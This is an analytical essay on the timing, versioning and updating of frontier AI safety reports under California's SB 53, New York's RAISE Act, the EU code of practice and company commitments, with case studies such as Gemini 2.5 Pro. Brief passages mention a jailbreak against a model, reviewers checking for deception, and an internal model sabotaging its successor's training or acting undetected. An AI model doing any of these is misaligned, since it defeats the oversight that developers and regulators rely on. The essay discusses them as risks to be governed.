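# When Frontier AI Safety Reports Should Be Published, Versioned and Updated

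## What a frontier safety report is and why its date matters

In a frontier AI safety report, a developer describes what a particular AI model can do, what risks it poses and what safeguards limit those risks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers began publishing these reports voluntarily, and since 2025 a California statute and a European code of practice have attached obligations to them. A report describes a model at one moment. The developer may later change the model, or a better test may overturn a result, so readers need to know when the developer made each claim and which version it describes.

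### The forms a report takes

Developers mostly call a frontier safety report a model card or a system card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, standard sheet about a trained model. A system card covers the model together with the filters, tools and instructions around it. Few people still distinguish the two, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) treat them as synonyms in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

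Documents under either name vary in what they cover. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents from five leading developers and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 document covered safety testing most extensively, while xAI's Grok 4.1 document concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk. Across 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, but safety-critical categories often appeared less than half the time.

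California's version is the transparency report, which Senate Bill 53 introduced in September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish one before or at deployment. The report gives the model's release date, intended uses and similar basic information. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, so a smaller frontier developer can comply with a document that contains no risk findings. A system card or model card counts if it contains the required information.

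The European Union's version is the Model Report, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, called these reports "basically system cards", but developers send them to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, and the public gets a summary at most. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the conditions for publishing even that summary as too narrow. CDT (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, makes the general point that a company can document a system completely and still show outsiders very little.

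Public reports have several kinds of readers. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) names researchers and policymakers, and adds that comparison is hard because developers run different tests, or the same test with different settings. Engineers and compliance staff at companies that build on a model need to know its limits. One investor group told NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, that without such information investors must trust a company's marketing. Independent critics also use the reports. For example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *GPT 5.5*) starts from the system card whenever there is one.

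### Report and framework

A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's standing policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from all its models. It sets out in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do if a model reaches them. In a frontier safety report, the developer applies that policy to one model.

Frameworks and reports follow different schedules. Large developers in California must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Reports are timed to events in a model's lifecycle. The order also matters because, as CSET notes, setting risk criteria beforehand prevents developers from loosening their tolerance when they decide whether to release a model. That protection weakens if a company rewrites its framework in the same week that it writes the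 report.

### The life of a model

Testing starts before training ends. Signatories of the EU code run light evaluations at points they choose in advance, which they may define by elapsed time, computing power used or development milestone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). How much any test reveals depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation gives reassuring results that a stronger attempt may later overturn, and the code calls for a safety margin to allow for this.

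Internal deployment often follows, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, sometimes months before anyone else does and sometimes with no later release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. California requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". Developers have seldom published reports this early.

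Public release comes next, when people outside the company can use the model. A preview counts unless a particular rule excludes it. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, after delaying wider release at the US government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In April, Anthropic had given its Mythos model only to selected firms so that they could patch important software, but it still published a system card, which Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed at length in *Claude Mythos*. Under California's statute, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That definition seems to cover previews given to partners for their own work, but not access given to hired testers.

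General release, when any customer can sign up, gives the largest number of people access to the model. Developers have usually published safety reports at this stage, and critics notice when one is missing.

Afterwards, developers retrain the model, change its instructions, add tools and adjust its filters. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not sort users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreak attempts. The release, suspension and return were separate risk decisions about the same model, and a description of its safeguards from 9 June would have been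 incomplete by July.

The sequence ends with retirement, when the developer withdraws the model from service. A model is never fully retired if the developer has offered its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for download, because copies stay in use whatever the developer decides. EU signatories must keep records of their risk management for at least ten years, so these records remain after the model is withdrawn.

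### What the companies promised

The expectation of a report for each major model goes back to July 2023, when leading AI companies made promises at the White House. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) commits them to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering safety evaluations, important limitations, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. The scope includes only models more powerful overall than any released at the time. In October 2023 the G7 countries followed with a voluntary code under which companies, including Google, agreed to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

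The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came next, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including Amazon, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, and the British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists them all. The government's page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also bears the date 7 February 2025, when officials added more signatories.

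The copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains only one publication deadline: each company was to publish its framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Companies also promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training, but the text sets no deadline for sharing those assessments. It lists public reporting of capabilities and limitations among current best practices, with no date and no mention of one report per model. Nor does it set a date for companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry out these commitments, which they promised to do except where disclosure would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. A company that changes its approach must explain why in public updates, at a time of its choosing.

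A company that tested a model before launch and published the results two months later would have kept every promise with a deadline that it made in Seoul. Critics have read the promises more strictly. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the newsletter Transformer called the omission a broken promise to the US government, and Kevin Bankston of CDT complained to Nolan and Kahn that safety reporting was not keeping pace with releases.

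Critics who say safety reports come out too late find their best textual support in the White House document. Its preamble gives companies a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and explains that this means testing them and making the results public. On that reading, companies must publish the results before launch. But the numbered commitment sets no deadline, so the charge of lateness rests more on the evident purpose of the promises than on their words. California's legislators found in SB 53 that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently, and that the law needed to require timely information for the public.

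### Three uses, three due dates

The deadline for a report depends on its purpose. One purpose is to inform the decision to release a model. Under the EU code, a Model Report must justify in detail why the developer judged the risks acceptable, which makes sense only if someone can read the justification and still decide against release. The report therefore has to exist some time before that decision. If internal use is dangerous, the report has to exist before internal use begins.

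An early report does not necessarily have to be public, because a board or a regulator can work from a private document. Charnock and colleagues designed their proposals for both public system cards and private periodic reports, since disclosure has risks of its own. But if a report is purely private, outsiders have to trust that it influences decisions. GovAI noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the 2023 promises did not explain how red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) would affect a decision to deploy. The promises also did not specify whether outside experts would test the version about to ship or an earlier one that might still change.

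A report also warns users and outside testers. Companies that build products on a model can judge the risks of their application only if the developer tells them what the model does badly. Independent testers work faster when they know what the developer has already tried. Both groups need the report when they get access. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made this case to Nolan and Kahn by comparing AI models to cars and planes, which nobody would bring to market before checking that they were safe. The comparison is fair about launch day, but it understates how much developers learn later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every harm, and recommends a system for reporting harms after release. A warning therefore has to stay accurate for as long as people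 use the model, which a launch-day deadline alone cannot ensure.

The remaining use is holding the developer to account. Transformer argued that, without a model card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any safety evaluations, and that transparency is the only means of enforcement where companies regulate themselves. A late report still puts claims on the record, but it is worth less than a prompt one because the developer writes it knowing how the launch went. Accountability depends most on a fixed text with a reliable date. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Applying that test requires knowing what the developer claimed on a given day and what it knew by then.

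These purposes conflict in practice. A user is best served by a page that the developer corrects the moment it learns something new; an investigator wants the page as it stood on launch day, errors included. A single due date cannot settle that, and a complete rule has to answer four questions:

1. When is the report due? The rule must tie the date to an event, such as the start of internal deployment or the first outside access, and must fix what counts as that event.
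2. Which model does it cover? A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that never points to anything else. An alias is a name that stays the same while the developer replaces the snapshot behind it. Even one snapshot can sit behind two products: GPT-5.5-Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with far more computing power per answer, and OpenAI tested it separately only in places.
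3. What forces an update? A trigger is an event or measured change that obliges the developer to revise a report or write a new one. Without triggers, and without a model changelog (a dated list of changes to the model or the system around it), developers can make silent updates, which alter how a deployed system behaves with no public notice tied to a version and date.
4. What becomes of old findings? A developer can keep a frozen report, which it never alters, and attach later news in a separate dated addendum. Or it can maintain a living document, which it revises in place, ideally with a report changelog that dates and explains each edit. Either way readers need to be able to tell a superseded finding, which was sound until newer evidence replaced it, from a withdrawn one, which its author no longer stands behind because it was wrong or unsupported.

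## Publishing at or before public release

Most rules on when to publish a safety report set the deadline relative to the model's public release. A developer might have to publish several weeks before release, so that outsiders can read the report and object while the company can still hold the model back. It might instead have to publish on release day or within a grace period afterwards. Some developers, such as the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, owe a report with no deadline, so nobody can show that it is late.

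A rule also has to specify whether the developer publishes the report or shows it to a regulator in confidence. Some proposals would give the regulator the model itself to test. The regulator could then check the developer's claims, but the public would see the results only if someone published them.

### Review before release

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed that an American standards body review AI models before release. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street under government oversight. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he hoped to see it working before the end of the year.

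In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that laboratories would at first volunteer their models "for review up to 30 days before release". Once the review's tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Reviewers would measure a model's capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and could look for deception or attempts to get round safeguards.

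Hassabis proposed that developers share models "up to" 30 days before release. This is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would still be taking part in the voluntary scheme. Fortune (2026) reported the proposal as "at least 30 days", which would guarantee reviewers a month. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* left out the qualifier and wrote of sharing models 30 days before release. Hassabis sets no minimum for the compulsory stage either, though a developer that had to pass the tests would have a good reason to submit early.

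In his plan, Hassabis lists model cards only among the good practices that laboratories would "be encouraged to adopt", and he sets no date for them. A model could therefore spend a month with the reviewers, pass, and reach the public without any report. The reviewers would have power over the release that readers of a public report lack, but customers and independent researchers would have to take the reviewers' word for the result.

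### Rules that set release day

Anthropic proposed a release-day rule on 7 July 2025, when no American law required a report. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) calls for a system card to be "publicly disclosed at deployment, and updated if the model is substantially revised". The company's two-page outline of its proposed legislation, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, makes the card due "at the time of deployment" of a new model, or when the developer adds "a substantial and new capability" to an old one. Neither document defines deployment.

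The outline also gives companies a "30-day right to cure". In American law, a clause like this usually lets a company avoid a penalty if it fixes a violation within the stated time after an official complains. Anthropic's outline does not specify when the 30 days start. If they start with a complaint, a developer could launch with no card, wait for a letter from the attorney general and publish within 30 days without penalty, so the deadline that carries a penalty would fall at least a month after release.

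California's SB 53 followed in September and took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explained. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or "substantially modified" model. The law leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides what counts as a substantial modification.

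The statute's triggering event is deployment, defined as making a model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition does not mention price, the number of users or labels such as "beta" and "preview". It excludes only access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

SB 53 specifies when a large developer must publish its report, but not when it must run the tests. The report has to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments the developer conducted under its framework, so a developer that had conducted none would have nothing to summarise. SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy", and requires the developer to follow the framework. This partly fills the gap, because a developer that launched first and tested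 later would probably be in breach of its own framework, even if it posted a nearly empty report on time.

New York's rule is almost a copy of California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of "deploy", its exclusion for development and evaluation, and its "before, or concurrently with" deadline. The original version of the act required no transparency report, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, traces the new requirement to the California law. The governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

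The New York act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, which must include nearly every commercial frontier model, so in practice a second attorney general can sue over the same missing report. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, with no right to cure. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to publish basic information, but the penalty clause names only large ones. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the prospect of a public lawsuit probably matters more than the fine.

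### The European grace period

The grace period in the EU's code of practice applies to the copy of the report that goes to the regulator. Under Measure 7.7, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories are to give the AI Office access to the Model Report "by the time they place a model on the market". A company may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay.

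The interim report must include the company's justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and how the company decided to go ahead. It must also include anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique. The evaluation results, sample outputs and any reports from outside testers come under other measures and can wait for the full version, so the AI Office may have the company's conclusion without most of the supporting evidence for up to three weeks.

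This extra time applies only to the paperwork. Measure 1.2 requires the company to complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market, even if the report is late. The code sets one deadline before release, which requires a signatory to have approved its safety framework internally at least two weeks before market placement. A signatory can still submit the model report on launch day, so the AI Office is not guaranteed time to read it before release.

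The AI Act treats a model as placed on the market when a company first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges. A free preview in the EU therefore counts as placing the model on the market. Because a preview offered only outside the EU doesn't count, the AI Office could receive a model's report well after Americans had begun using the model.

The Future of Life Institute's copy of the code sets no deadline for publishing a summary of the Model Report. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish one only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", after removing sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken the safeguards. They need not publish one for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already judged safe. A signatory could deliver its report to Brussels on time and publish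 the summary a year later without missing any deadline in the code.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) noted that the model was almost certainly covered by Google's 2023 White House promise to publish reports, because Google had called it its most capable yet. Google published a six-page card on 16 April.

Google denied that it had broken any promise. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the company was calling the model a "preview" and said it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made a final version fully available. Google also said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". But the public could already use the preview through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, with some limits, and Google was offering it widely to American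 college students.

Kevin Bankston of CDT, who had already complained about the missing card, called the new one "meager". It lacked key results, including those from red-teaming for dangerous outputs such as instructions for biological weapons. He thought the delay and the gaps suggested that Google had not finished testing before release and perhaps still had not. Another possibility, he said, was that Google had finished its tests but now held back results until a model reached all its users.

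On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with more detail on specific evaluations. According to TIME, it concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report seems to have followed in late June.

The table compares the two April documents with three possible deadlines. It counts business days from the day after release and ignores public holidays.

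| Deadline | Last day allowed | Six-page card (16 April) | 17-page document (28 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release day | 25 March | 22 days late | 34 days late |
| 15 business days | 15 April | 1 business day late | 9 business days late |
| One month | 25 April | 9 days early | 3 days late |

None of the rules described above bound Google at the time. The final EU code and Anthropic's proposal came out in July 2025, and the two American statutes came later. The European limit applies to a confidential report to a regulator, so the middle row uses only its length. To use that extra time, Google would have had to send an interim report straight away.

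Whether Google would have met a one-month rule depends on which document counts as the report. If Bankston's description is right, the six-page card probably would not have met SB 53's requirements for large developers, which also cover the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The 28 April document seems closer to meeting them. A deadline without minimum contents gives companies an incentive to publish a thin report and add the details later.

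On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) organised and published. They based the charge on paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, which concerns how companies explain outsiders' role in assessing risk. This is a reasonable basis for complaining that Google would not name its testers, but a weaker one for complaining about the three-week delay, because the Seoul text sets no date for such explanations.

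*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the letter's signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release. They also asked for the names of all government agencies and independent testers involved, with exact testing dates. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and with outside specialists including Apollo Research and Dreadnode.

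### Previews and other ways out

A rule that sets the deadline at general release leaves a large loophole, since a company can keep a model in preview for months while anyone with an account uses it. The release of OpenAI's Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for minutes at a time and writes up what it finds, followed a similar pattern to Gemini's. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan, using a version of o3, which it had not yet released separately. The system card is dated 25 February, when OpenAI extended the tool to cheaper plans. The card was on time if release means this wider access, but 23 days late if it means first paid access.

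Under California's wording, most such cases would go against the developer, because subscribers and AI Studio users are third parties who could use the models. The developer could still invoke the exclusion for access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. A company could argue that it runs a preview to collect feedback, and that this is a form of evaluation. That would be plausible for a few dozen invited testers told to look for faults, but hard to maintain for a product offered to college students who want help with their coursework. The California Legislature did not specify whether the developer's or the user's purpose counts, and the answer could decide a dispute over a mid-sized preview.

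The parliamentarians' definition is simpler but narrower. "Publicly accessible" covers Gemini 2.5 Pro but not previews for selected companies, such as those of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026. California's definition covers both previews if the companies received the models for their own work. This difference matters because developers tend to restrict access when they are most worried about what a model can do. Anthropic's card for Mythos shows that a developer can produce a report before general release.

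Developers can also avoid publishing a report by saying that a model is not important enough to need one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Yet OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published safety results. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a risk threshold that GPT-4o had not.

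OpenAI's defence was reasonable under the White House promise, which covered only the most powerful models. It would fail in California if GPT-4.1 was over the computing threshold, because coverage under the statute doesn't depend on how a model ranks against the developer's other models. Hassabis's plan would bring the ranking problem back in another form. His standards body would use benchmark scores to decide which models to cover, so somebody would have to run the benchmarks before the review could start.

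### Whether the case for release day holds

The argument for a release-day deadline has three premises: the public's exposure to a model begins at release, the developer should have finished its safety tests by then and so have results to publish, and a later report cannot affect the decision to release. If all three are true, publishing by release day seems to be the minimum a developer should do.

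People outside the company are first exposed to a model's risks at release, if release means the first outside access. For harms that increase with use, such as bad medical advice, Google could fairly argue that a limited preview needs only a short model card and general release a full one. That argument is weaker for catastrophic misuse, because a person who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one account. The publication date matters even more for models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4, because Meta cannot recall the copies if a later report contains bad news. A rule that requires publication by release day also does not address the risks that staff may face from a model long before then.

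The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, and the EU code requires a full assessment before market placement. If a company has done this work, a release-day deadline only adds the task of writing it up. That takes time, and a developer in a hurry may publish a worse report, but the EU's allowance of 15 extra business days seems about right for the task.

A missing report does not prove that the developer skipped the tests. The company may be slow to write, or it may have chosen to wait, as Bankston allowed. But a report published on release day can contain only tests that the developer had run by then. Readers of Google's document of 28 April could not infer from its date whether Google had run the evaluations in February or in April. A late report gives readers this information only if it dates each test, so the parliamentarians' request for exact testing dates was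 sensible.

The premise about the decision is the weakest, because launch is seldom the last decision. A late report cannot affect the original launch, but it can still influence later decisions. Google published its six-page card while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still in preview, early enough for a bad result to delay the final version. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it.

The same premise also counts against publishing on the day of release. By that morning the company has made its decision, briefed journalists and prepared its servers, and outsiders have no time to read a long technical document, find a flaw and persuade the company to stop. If the aim is to let outsiders influence the release, a release-day report is almost as ineffective as one published three weeks later.

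A report published on release day still warns customers and testers in time, and it gives an attorney general a text to hold the company to from the first day of sale. The deadline may also lead staff to run the tests properly, because they know critics will read the results at launch. How large this effect would be is a guess, but the effect does not depend on outsiders having time to object. These benefits justify a release-day rule, though they are more modest than the argument about influencing the release decision implies.

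Outsiders need the report before launch day if they are to influence the launch, but publishing it weeks ahead has drawbacks. The developer would reveal its product to competitors and might describe weaknesses it had not yet fixed. It might also change the model after publishing, so that the report no longer matched the released version. A confidential review avoids most of these problems. The developer could give a regulator the model and a draft report a fixed number of days before the first outside access, then publish the final report on the day access begins. That number would have to be a minimum, because Hassabis's "up to 30 days" would let a company under pressure from a rival cut the review to a few hours.

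## Fixed schedules and reports on internal use

Reporting requirements tied to a model's release, even those that call for a confidential review before launch, don't cover models that a company uses only internally. The usual alternative is for developers to report every three or six months on the models they have in use, including those not available to customers. Some researchers would also have developers report whenever they start using a clearly riskier model internally.

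### The case against waiting for release

AI companies release models in a hurry, and each launch already takes work from many teams. If a company cannot launch until it has finished a report, managers will press staff to finish it by a fixed launch date, and the report will get worse. The rush also wastes the time of safety researchers, who could learn more from an odd test result if they had a month to investigate.

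There is little direct evidence for this. The Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the company's safety framework in early 2026 wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts". The employee had inside knowledge but had also pushed for the change for about a year, and the remark wasn't specifically about release deadlines. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had little detail even though no law set a date for it.

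Any deadline can cause a rush, but a quarterly report doesn't delay a product, so fewer people in the company have a reason to pressure its authors. The drawback is that the authors may struggle to get anyone's attention, because they lack some of the power they would have if they could delay a launch by refusing to sign.

A more serious complaint is that release comes too late. By launch day the developer's staff have usually worked with the model for weeks, and a thief could have stolen it at any time since training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's own code. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. A release-day report would describe a risk the company had already been taking,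 and it might encourage staff and regulators to think a model is harmless until it ships.

Nobody has measured how much of the risk comes from internal use, and the answer depends on the harm. A model could sabotage the training of its successor before either is released, but criminals usually can't misuse a model until it is released. For example, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that it did not plan to make the model generally available because wide access would help attackers break into major operating systems and browsers.

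A company may also never release a model. This matters little if the model is only slightly better than the company's public ones, but a great deal if it is a year ahead of anything on sale. Delaney and colleagues think companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. Requiring a report only on release gives companies a slight further reason to keep such models private, though writing a report costs little compared with the revenue from a new model.

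### Quarterly reports and the buffer they need

A deadline about a month after release would ease the rush but would still leave out unreleased models. Quarterly reports could include them. To limit the burden, lawmakers could require reports on an unreleased model only if it was clearly more capable than the company's public models and staff had used it for longer than a set period. They could also exempt models below some absolute level of capability. To avoid revealing an upcoming product, the company could be allowed to wait a few months before publishing.

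Together, these concessions could mean that the public first reads about a model seven months after staff began using it: one month of internal use before the model qualifies, three months if it just misses a quarterly date, and three more if the report is then delayed.

Requiring the report before internal use would close that gap, but it would make the rush worse. Developers change their internal models constantly, and it can be hard to say when training ends and use begins. Companies would also resist announcing models they had not decided to sell.

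With any fixed schedule, readers have to treat an older model's results as evidence about a newer one until the next report. That is reasonable if progress is gradual and the company's safeguards are already strong enough for any model it has a realistic chance of training in the next several months, ideally the next six. Anthropic's framework relied on similar reasoning before 2026. It required stronger security only after tests had shown that a model needed it, and it required those tests only before release, although the model had been worth stealing since it was trained.

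Progress in 2026 makes the buffer hard to maintain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task, in skilled human working time, a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. At these rates, models can handle tasks 1.6 to 2 times as long after three months, and 2.7 to 4.1 times as long after six.

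Dangerous capabilities can also arrive faster than the trend suggests. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026 (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*). It placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level on 1 September (*Path to Astra*). With a six-month buffer, OpenAI would have needed safeguards fit for a Critical model by the start of March, less than a month after it first applied its High safeguards.

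AI may also speed up its own development. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed that staff using Mythos Preview reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. Such estimates are a poor measure of how fast research advances, but they are some reason for shorter intervals between reports. A quarterly schedule with a well-tested buffer still looks workable. A six-monthly schedule depends on companies predicting the abilities of models they have not yet trained, and in cybersecurity those predictions would have had to be very accurate.

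### A report for each riskier internal model

Delaney and colleagues published their guide on 27 April 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They want a developer to report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with quarterly reports as a backstop. Each report would contain a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is acceptably safe. The regulator would receive as complete a report as reasonably possible, and the public could see a redacted summary.

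The safety case must cover harmful actions by the AI itself and misuse or theft of the AI by employees or contractors. For both, the developer considers means (the ability to do harm, including secretly), motive (the inclination to do it) and opportunity (the chance to do it undetected, given the company's access controls and monitoring).

The developer then works through a decision tree with three questions:

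1. **Is the system in scope?** It is if it poses a higher risk than any system the developer has released. It might be more capable, have fewer safety features, or have gone through a new kind of training that makes bad intentions harder to rule out, such as training to reason in numbers instead of words. Fixing a bug or adding one tool doesn't bring a system into scope by itself. If the system is out of scope, the developer owes nothing beyond any other reporting duties.
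2. **Has something invalidated the previous safety case?** If there is no previous case, the answer is yes. It is also yes if the risk from means, motive or opportunity has gone up since the last report, or if there has been a serious and unforeseen incident. The developer then has 14 days to submit an update, which must be comprehensive if the case has largely collapsed and can otherwise be limited to the factors that changed.
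3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the developer submits a quarterly report, which can be much like the previous one if it has deployed no new high-risk system.

Suppose a company has already assessed an internal coding model. If it fixes a fault in one of the model's tools, it can wait until the quarterly report to disclose the fix. If it then stops monitoring the model's work, the model has more opportunity to do harm, and the company must send the regulator a targeted update within 14 days. If it replaces the model with one that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, its earlier argument that the model lacked the means to do harm no longer holds, and it needs a new safety case.

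The quarterly backstop addresses a problem specific to internal models. Developers often run short-lived variants and make small changes, none of which would justify a new report on its own. Over three months, these changes may add up to a noticeably riskier system than the one in the last report, and a fixed date makes developers assess their combined effect.

The scope test could exclude some dangerous models because it compares an internal system with the developer's own public ones. A company that had released a risky model could therefore leave out an internal model of similar risk. The guide also asks the developer to argue that internal use adds little risk to what is already publicly available. As public models become more dangerous, that argument gets easier to make even if nothing inside the company becomes safer. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer could similarly point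 to a competitor's weaker practices to justify its own.

The 14 days also start too late for the report to inform the first decision to use the model. A regulator would learn about the model when it was already in use, and could at most persuade the company to restrict it. Fourteen days is also a short time to write a comprehensive safety case, so companies would again have to rush, just at a different stage. Delaney and colleagues would let companies reuse recent test results that are still valid and write shorter reports when little has changed, but this helps more with routine updates than with important ones.

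### Fixed dates or events

Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment differently. They count any model a company uses for privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes its research, development or operations, even if customers can also use it. Training code, safety evaluations and the production of training data qualify. A developer therefore cannot remove a model from this category simply by releasing it.

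Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report on internal use to a section within a system card. The section would be convenient, because developers already write the cards, but it might cover only the work that went into the model being released and could omit months of other internal research. A periodic report would cover that research and would not depend on companies continuing to publish system cards, though developers would have to set up a new process.

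They think a fixed schedule is simpler to enforce and easier to verify, because a regulator can tell from the date alone that a report is late. Reports that follow significant changes could be more informative, but they depend on the developer to monitor itself and could strain its staff. Internal systems also change almost continuously through further training and new tools, so there may be no obvious time to report.

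They propose combining the two, with a report due whenever a developer's use of internal models changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Following Delaney and colleagues, they count a change as significant if it undermines the last safety case. They also want developers to report new privileged uses that the last safety case already covers. Otherwise, a company could hand its safety evaluations to a model without disclosing it, on the grounds that the overall risk was unchanged.

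Unlike the 14-day limit, though, "whenever" doesn't specify how long a developer may take to write the report, so only the 90-day rule would be easy to enforce in a dispute. Charnock and colleagues concede that significant changes may be frequent, and that companies might rush the reports or prepare them improperly. This resembles the objection to release-day reports, and it suggests that the event-driven part should be short and the thorough work left for the fixed date.

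A regulator that receives a report on time still has to decide whether to believe it, and outsiders cannot test an internal model for themselves as they can a public one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks, which Charnock and colleagues describe as the first to compare companies in this way. An auditor could also check whether a company has sensible policies on when to test and disclose, and whether it follows them. That would suit models that change too often for anyone to audit each version.

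### The schedules in force

California, the EU and Anthropic have each adopted a reporting schedule, and New York's starts in 2027. The schedules cover different models, and the reports go to different readers.

| Rule | Interval | What it covers | Who receives it | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Three months | Catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | The developer may use "another reasonable schedule" |
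| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Three months | The same | State regulator | The same |
| EU code of practice | Six months | The developer's most capable models on the market | The AI Office | Three exemptions |
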